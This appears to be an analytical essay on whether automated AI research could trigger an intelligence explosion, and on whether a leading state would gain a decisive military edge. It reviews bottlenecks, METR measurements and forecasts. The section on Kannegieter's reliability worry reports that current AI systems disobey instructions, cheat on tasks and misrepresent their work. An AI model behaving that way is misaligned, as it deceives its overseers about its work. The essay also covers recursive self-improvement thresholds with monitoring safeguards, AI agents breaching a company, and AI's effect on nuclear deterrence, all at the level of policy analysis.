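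In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means infinite output by a fixed date, which is best read as a sign of strong acceleration. They find that tasks that are hard to automate do not change this result, provided that automation advances fast enough. But Chan and colleagues, who include two of the same economists, acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

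The hardware loop is much slower, so an acceleration that depended on new factories and power stations would give governments more warning than one inside existing data centres. Much of it would also be visible from outside. The loop might still become powerful eventually. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* put the chance that chip production alone could sustain an acceleration at about 80%. The estimate relied on then-unpublished mathematics by Halperin and Houlden, who wrote the network model with two others, so it adds little independent support.

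*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also argues that a shortage of people, compute or data can break the software loop, but that higher output can ease the shortage by paying for more chips and data collection. An AI company whose revenue rises with each model can soon buy more chips.

### Objections from 2024

In 2024, critics mostly doubted that AI could do research at all. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) replied to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* two months after it appeared. He thought Aschenbrenner's forecast depended on several leaps of faith, most importantly that models could reason. Leading models scored at most 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that deliberately avoid language, while people averaged 84%. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten multiplications right once the numbers reached five digits. Models could write pieces of code,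 but failed when asked for a simple adjustment based on the same principles. He concluded that models matched patterns in their training data without learning the underlying rules, so they would fail at research, which constantly presents new situations.

Much of this is now out of date. The best models score above the human average that Kannegieter gave for those puzzles. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them and complete research tasks that take experts hours or days. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops sometimes have laxer standards. The forecast depends more on whether AI systems can do this work than on whether they "really" reason.

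Kannegieter's worry about reliability has held up better. He argued that an AI researcher that fabricated even a small share of its results, and then built on them, would soon be useless. Chan and colleagues report that current systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. Automated tests catch many such errors when the task is to make code run faster. They help much less with choosing a line of research for the next six months, because a bad choice may not become apparent for a long time.

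Kannegieter also objected to Aschenbrenner's "unhobbling", saying that internet access and other tools would not teach a model when to use them or which results to trust. Agents have since become more capable, which counts against his objection. But he said only that overcoming these obstacles would take new tools and more time. That made him doubt AGI would arrive by 2027, and that date has not yet passed.

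### Data

Analysts cited by Kannegieter expected high-quality public training data to run out around 2028. Chan and colleagues think the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Adding automated researchers would not increase the amount of text people have written. People may also be unable to provide useful examples for systems that already surpass them.

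As Aschenbrenner guessed, developers increasingly avoid the problem by having models practise. A model makes many attempts at a mathematical or programming problem, a program checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. Kannegieter had asked how anyone could know that computer-generated data matched reality. For a proof or a piece of code, the check shows whether it is correct, regardless of whether a person wrote it.

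AI research suits this method well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow, expensive laboratory experiment. Much expertise has also never been written down. Kannegieter quotes an AI researcher and a journalist who found that experts often had solid answers they had never bothered to record.

A shortage of data therefore seems more likely to make an explosion uneven than to prevent it. AI could become far better at AI research, mathematics and hacking while improving more slowly at biology or military logistics. That would weaken Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence will soon make whole arsenals obsolete, because most weapons have to work in the physical world. A government might still have good reason to worry about a system that was superhuman only at hacking.

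### Long training runs

A large training run takes months, which limits how short each round of improvement can be. More automated researchers could design the next model sooner, but without a better method they could not make the same run finish earlier on the same chips.

Developers can give an existing model further training, or they can use gains in training efficiency to shorten new training runs. If software became four times as efficient, a company could train a model as good as before in about three weeks instead of three months, or a better model in the same three months. It can't get the full benefit of both, so faster rounds would bring smaller improvements, at least at first.

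AI already helps shorten training runs. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%. That would take less than a day off a three-month run. A feedback loop that depended on shorter runs would need much larger savings or a great many small ones. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much time-intensive steps would slow progress, and that it is unclear how much workarounds could help.

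### Too many researchers at once

In the standard model, each doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether a company goes from ten researchers to twenty or from ten million to twenty million. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work produces almost nothing of value, because two copies of an idea are no more useful than one.

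Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that a field can use only so much research effort at any given time. On this view, effective effort is either the effort available or the effort that existing tools can divide, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. Software that lets many AI agents work on one project raises the ceiling, as does a simulator accurate enough to test several changes at once.

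Trammell distinguishes two sources of the limit in AI research. First, some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments side by side but do not shorten any one of them, though faster chips would. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. They could not escape these limits by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion parameters would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

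The outcome in his model then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the automated workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing lasting acceleration.

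Automated researchers have some advantages over people here. A new copy starts with everything the others know and can read all their code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large, one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But the copies also share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although developers should eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than any human team. Trammell's ceiling also would not directly prevent the progress Ord mentions, in which each AI researcher becomes more capable.

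Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and he believes a lack of researchers has usually been the more important limit in the past. His argument is logically persuasive, but it does not establish whether the ceiling is a thousand automated researchers or a hundred million, and he acknowledges that hardly anyone has tried to measure it.

### Which limit has the best evidence

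A shortage of compute for experiments is the best-supported bottleneck, though the evidence is thin. It is the only limit here for which researchers have estimated the crucial number from AI companies' behaviour. Ho and Whitfill's cut to a third, which puts every estimate of r below 1, also supports it. However, Parker Whitfill co-wrote both papers, and the baseline estimate in one of them suggests no bottleneck. Long training runs exist, but nobody knows how far developers could shorten or avoid them.

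Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly. A trial could give research teams the same problem, such as training a small language model to a fixed standard with less compute, and randomly assign them different amounts of labour and chips. Those amounts would have to differ greatly. As the table above shows, doubling the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, which would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. With a thousand times the labour, output would rise to about 2 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and 266 times if σ is 2. A company could run a trial on that scale with AI agents, though not with human researchers.

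Trammell suggests a similar test for his own ceiling. Researchers would give growing numbers of agents a fixed period to improve the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. That test alone could not distinguish his explanation from a shortage of chips, because progress would level off either way. The trial should therefore also give some of the largest groups more chips for experiments. If progress picks up again, compute was the limit. If it doesn't, the agents probably had trouble working together, or the remaining steps had to happen in sequence.

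The last step would be to test the improvements on much larger models. If most still worked, small experiments could substitute for large ones, and Whitfill and Wu's baseline would be the better guide. If most failed, an automated workforce would need frontier-sized experiments to make progress, and its speed would depend on how many the company's chips could run. Only a few companies have enough chips for this test, so outsiders would learn the results only if those companies cooperated or were legally required to report them.

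## What has been measured, and what forecasters expect

AI companies hold most of the data that would settle these questions. Starting in August 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spend eleven weeks inside the company studying internal data and interviewing researchers. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. This is the most direct measurement of the feedback loop so far, but outsiders can check little of it. The other evidence comes from tests of AI models and the companies' own statistics.

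### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress. METR records how long skilled people take to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, measured by how long they take people. The model usually finishes them several times faster.

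*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could complete tasks of about four minutes in 2023, GPT-5 tasks of about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of about twelve hours in February 2026.

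The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can only put an upper limit on a model's horizon if the model fails enough of the tasks, and the best models were failing few of them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also guessed that correcting errors in the human completion times could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

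*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's results on a harder set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to a report in The Information summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The longer tasks restore some of the test's ability to measure stronger models. But the human completion times for these tasks are estimates, so "a week" is probably less precise than the earlier "three hours".

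In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. The objection about the sample affects the length of the horizon more than its growth, because METR compares old and new models against the same human times. The objection about the tasks is more serious, because they come with clear instructions and a program that scores the answer, and they require no knowledge of a particular company's code. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

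### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures on its own use of AI. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a broader measure, the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" while people supervise at a high level. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Chan and colleagues date the under-1% figure to March.

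All of these figures are self-reported. Anthropic acknowledged that it also used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A model could overrate another model's contribution, though a consistent bias would distort the estimated level more than the increase over time. Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its share of the progress. Claude might lead a quarter of the projects while people keep the most important ones.

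OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term refers to a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

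Employees' own estimates of their productivity are the weakest evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

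### Research without an answer key

AI does much worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is METR's own work, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results fit how companies now train models, using problems whose answers a program can check.

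Kirgis and colleagues tested this on real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the questions their own way, which may have made them hard to please. Still, the result agrees with METR's.

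METR has also compared what people and agents achieve for the same money. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 recorded improvements. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took a person about 16 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed, and cost about $2,500. It then had six models try to improve on a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each attempt. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

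METR uses such results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives a range from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. METR calls the cost of human work very uncertain, and the agents started from a record that people had already refined heavily. But the gains were small even though the test has a clear score, which should favour AI.

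The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical about OpenAI, and in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) he reads the results on the company's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the newest models are not much better than their predecessors at finishing those tasks alone. But researchers could still have become faster by giving the models the parts they do well and completing the rest themselves.

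### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The number matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

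Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version of its report, which put the central estimate of the factor just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the factor could plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

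METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

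The estimate depends on which models are included. Three unreleased models support the steeper trend. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which left them out, had given a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). When METR added models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4, and other reasonable choices moved it between 1.1 and 2.9. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may understate its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

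METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stresses how uncertain that share is. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled its speed could therefore be true by METR's numbers, though the evidence is too rough to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but speaks here for herself, thinks, based on the same report, that Anthropic has crossed its threshold.

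Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the conclusion. Members of the team also disagreed with one another, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

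Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would help every competitor. But the redactions also mean the public has to trust METR, which took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to welcome evidence of rapid progress, but it had no obvious reason to want to cross its own safety threshold.

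### Why so much automation brings so little speed

Amdahl's law accounts for much of the gap. If AI makes researchers twelve times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, a project that used to take 100 hours takes just under 50. The researchers could truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the work they hand over, even though the whole project goes only about twice as fast. The 45 hours that AI doesn't shorten might go into waiting for experiments, deciding what to try next and working out why a result looks wrong.

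Anthropic's 26% leads to a similar conclusion. If Claude did a quarter of the research without taking up any human time, and people did the rest without help, the company would get about a third more research done per researcher. The gain would be smaller if Claude mainly ran experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. METR's interviews suggest that AI contributes mainly as an assistant, and the share of work that AI leads does not include that help.

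Tadepalli's distinction between capability and efficiency gives another reason. If models learn new kinds of research task faster than they become more efficient to run, the company has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

A twofold acceleration may also not be self-sustaining. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI alone could keep speeding up AI progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Based on this work, Chan and colleagues think automation is close to that point but has not reached it.

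The feedback model shows roughly how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient in a year and the returns to research effort, r, are 1.5. Further improvements are then harder to find, so research effort has to grow by a factor of 3^(1/1.5), or about 2.1, to keep the pace steady. If AI alone had raised effort by a factor of 1.8 that year, progress would slow once the company stopped adding people and chips. With an r of 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the required factor is about 1.8, so AI's contribution would be just enough to keep the pace steady.

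This example is only an illustration. It assumes that doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress, and AI's contribution during the year was smaller than 1.8 because AI was already helping a year ago. But it shows how Anthropic could double its pace while the loop still depended on new staff and new data centres. It also suggests that a few more months of gains, or a slightly different estimate of r, could change the answer.

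### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they are about different events. The scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others, gives a date for the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply. Jack Clark of Anthropic has estimated when an AI could build its successor without human involvement. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, asks when a system will pass certain lists of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, about AI that outperforms professionals in general.

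| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, extrapolating | AI completes research projects that take people months | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes tests such as a conversation, a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
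| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General" AI, which must also do things like assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Metaculus forecasters expect two events with "general AI" in their names to happen four years apart. The later one requires robotics, which has improved more slowly than software. The institute's definition is more demanding in another way, because a single profession that AI failed to master would delay the date. A person could consistently expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI on the institute's definition in 2045, provided they did not expect that research to set off an intelligence explosion that quickly automated the remaining occupations.

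The institute's median date of 2050 would also be later if it did not assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability for that assumption was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the survey implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, although medians from a group of people do not combine exactly.

The early dates assume the recent trend in time horizons will continue. Starting from a 40-hour task in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach about ten working months by mid-2028. If the doubling time returned to seven months, it would reach only about seven weeks. Both figures assume it is good enough to succeed half the time on tasks with a clear score. A company that wanted an AI to run a ten-month project alone would need it to be much more reliable than that.

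Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies recently moved a much larger share of their training budgets into reinforcement learning, which lets models learn from practice. They can increase that share quickly while it is small, but not once it takes up much of the budget. Further gains would then depend on larger total budgets. Automated research could offset the slowdown if it found better methods fast enough, so Ord's forecast and Clark's both depend heavily on the strength of the feedback loop.

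The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved later and then earlier. A new model released in late 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before automating it fully. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and two colleagues brought their dates forward again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR's findings at Anthropic seven months later are evidence against the lower estimate of research speedup that had pushed the dates back.

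### How earlier forecasts have done

AI progress in mid-2025 was slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by the summer of 2025, but the best model scored about 75%. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, also compared METR's results for GPT-5 with the scenario's steepest curve, which required a time horizon of four hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August.

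The scenario has since done better on the speed of research. It predicted that AI would make algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic's twofold pace is several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the feedback will strengthen at least as fast as it did in 2026, which nobody has shown. It also starts from the twofold estimate, when the actual multiple could be as low as 1.3.

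More cautious forecasters underestimated the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra published her forecasts for the year on 14 January. Within weeks, she wrote on her blog, *Planned Obsolescence* (2026), that those for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, they would have reached about 11 hours by September 2026, whereas METR's newer tasks suggest about 40.

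The Forecasting Research Institute has found similar errors in its own surveys. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These errors are a good reason to think the survey's dates are too late, but only a weak reason to replace 2050 with 2028, because most of them concern mathematics and coding, where AI has improved fastest.

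### Aschenbrenner's dates

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. This has happened on tasks with a clear answer. A model that can complete a skilled programmer's week of work, even half the time, is ahead of most graduates in that field. The prediction is harder to score for work that calls for judgement, since he did not say which tasks would count.

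His slower schedule for research is more precise, starting with a speed-up of 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27. METR's figures imply that AI had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.8 times its old level by October 2026, which is within that range and early in the period. This is impressive for a forecast based largely on his own judgement, though the estimate covers only one company, and METR's lower estimates would put it below his range.

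His more important date, 2027, when he expects models to be able to do an AI researcher's or engineer's work for weeks on end, has not arrived. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models should succeed at month-long tasks half the time by about the middle of 2027, so he may well be right about the length of the work. His prediction about engineering also looks likely. Research requires models to choose questions and recognise a good answer, and METR's staff and the authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected nearly all the work of that kind that they saw. That study's agents used models from the first half of 2026, so repeating it in 2027 with new papers and more judges would test his forecast better than another increase in the time horizon would.

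## Would the leader gain a decisive military advantage?

Aschenbrenner's case for a national project assumes that the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. Katzke and Futerman argue against a race from the same assumption. It could be false even if Aschenbrenner is right about automated research. If so, coming second would be a setback that a country could survive, and both arguments would be much weaker.

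Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage only if military capability jumped very quickly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement, or see where it was leading and sabotage it. The jump would also have to take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. And the leading state would have to turn its AI's capabilities into working forces, which may be slow. Chan and colleagues note that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because it takes time to run experiments and set up supply chains for specialised materials.

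Specialists disagree about whether such a jump is likely. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND told a Senate committee that AGI might give the first state to build it "a decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). A month later Chessen and Martell called that idea dangerous and misguided.

### Slow adoption and quick copying

In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe compared AI with electricity and argued that general-purpose technologies shift power between states through slow, wide adoption. Katzke and Futerman, who cite them, accept that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably roughly keep up with the leader.

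On this view, a lead of a few months is worth little. Suppose an army needs five years to make full use of a new model, because it has to reorganise its data, retrain its officers and rewrite its procedures. If it starts six months before a rival that needs four years, the rival still finishes six months earlier. China might well be that rival in some fields. Chessen and Martell point out that China is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

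But some military uses of AI don't need wide adoption. An intelligence agency that already collects satellite images, for example, needs only a better way to analyse them. Ding and Dafoe's argument is therefore strong for armies as a whole but weaker for spying and hacking, where a small staff with one data centre could do a great deal.

Rivals can also copy the leader's models. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months. If that gap persists, a government with enough chips could soon run a model close to the leader's without espionage. The number of chips would still matter, because a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power can run only a tenth as many copies of the same model. The estimate also presumably covers only models that outsiders can test. A state project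 that kept its best system secret and stopped publishing its methods would probably have a lead of more than four months.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. An attacker could try to remove a rival's capability by destroying all its weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or shooting down whatever it launched. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said that AI could help with all three, but that the rival would have many ways to respond.

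**Submarines** are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the oceans are noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for surface wakes. Stefanick (2025) argues in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the same technology will do more to protect submarines than to expose them. American missile submarines hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russian and Chinese ones stay close to home, where aircraft, mines and sensors can guard them, and a country can maintain a sensor network more easily off its own coast than off an enemy's. Stefanick expects all three fleets to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

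*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies that supposedly threaten submarines and finds that only one, using AI to process the sounds that listening devices pick up, would improve detection. Sanchez considers this gain incremental. A Chinese defence study reached a very different result, according to Chen's South China Morning Post article, *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. Two analysts at a British defence institute replied, according to Asia Times, that such an AI system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how each target sounds.

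Even a 5% chance of survival for each missile submarine might be enough to deter an attack. If an attacker hunted ten submarines and each had an independent 5% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 40%. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

**Mobile missiles** are a more promising target. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and the United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material and narrow down where each truck might be. Narrowing the area would save warheads, which are limited in number, because an attacker would probably bombard the whole area with nuclear weapons. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, or move the trucks at night and under cloud. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that earlier studies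 underestimated the trucks' chances of survival by assuming that their crews would operate them badly, and that simple precautions keep them safe today.

AI can also help a country hide its weapons. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, expect new technology to offer ways to deceive an enemy as well as to track its weapons. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* gives the examples of fake images inserted into a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. An attacker would have to be sure that its AI had detected every such deception.

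**Missile defence** has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in under half an hour. AI could predict their paths and help tell warheads from decoys. But it would have to learn from data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy has good reason to hide or falsify that data. Winter-Levy puts the cost of one system under discussion in Washington at about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even against a perfect missile defence, a country could still smuggle in a bomb or send one by sea, and Russia is developing a nuclear-armed torpedo with a range of thousands of miles.

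AI's effect on **command systems** is the hardest to predict. The American network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and airborne command posts. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026), converting the network from analogue to digital equipment brings speed and resilience but also unprecedented vulnerabilities. An AI-assisted cyberattack might delay an order to retaliate long enough for other weapons to arrive. It would have less effect on a bunker 700 metres underground or on arrangements that take over when contact with the capital is lost. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

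### If AI made weapons cheap

The case that AI could break nuclear deterrence depends mainly on cost. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leader's cost of designing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leader could then afford fleets of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also cut deaths in a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which he fears would make governments less reluctant to order one.

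Pimpale's figures support a smaller saving. In the accounts of two rocket companies that he cites, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of a tenfold cut would have to come from factories and suppliers. Pimpale expects savings there too, since design and testing often account for most of the price of a specialised part.

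His missile defence example needs an even larger change. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make the two cost the same, and the defender would probably need more than one interceptor per missile.

The argument also depends on the rival's costs staying the same while the leader's fall sharply. That is hard to reconcile with open models being four months behind, unless the gap widens greatly. The rival could also watch the satellites go up for years and build more missiles in response. Pimpale replies that this would fail once each missile cost more than the means of destroying it, which is true if the leader's costs fall that far.

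### Hacking as a strategic weapon

A short lead is most likely to matter in cyberattacks, because they need no new factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as their example of a field where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They cite a July 2026 RAND paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, in which Sulmeyer observes that governments have long called cyberweapons strategic but have almost always used them for limited, tactical ends. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and never had enough experts for a sophisticated, large-scale attack. Sulmeyer expects AI agents to significantly expand the strategic potential of cyberattacks, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts.

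The war in Ukraine shows how much that shortage mattered. Many experts expected a sweeping Russian cyber offensive in 2022, but according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), cyberattacks played a relatively modest role, partly because a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI agents could do that work, and they have already breached a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. But nuclear command networks are among the best-protected systems a state owns, and an attacker would have to disable one at a chosen moment and keep it disabled.

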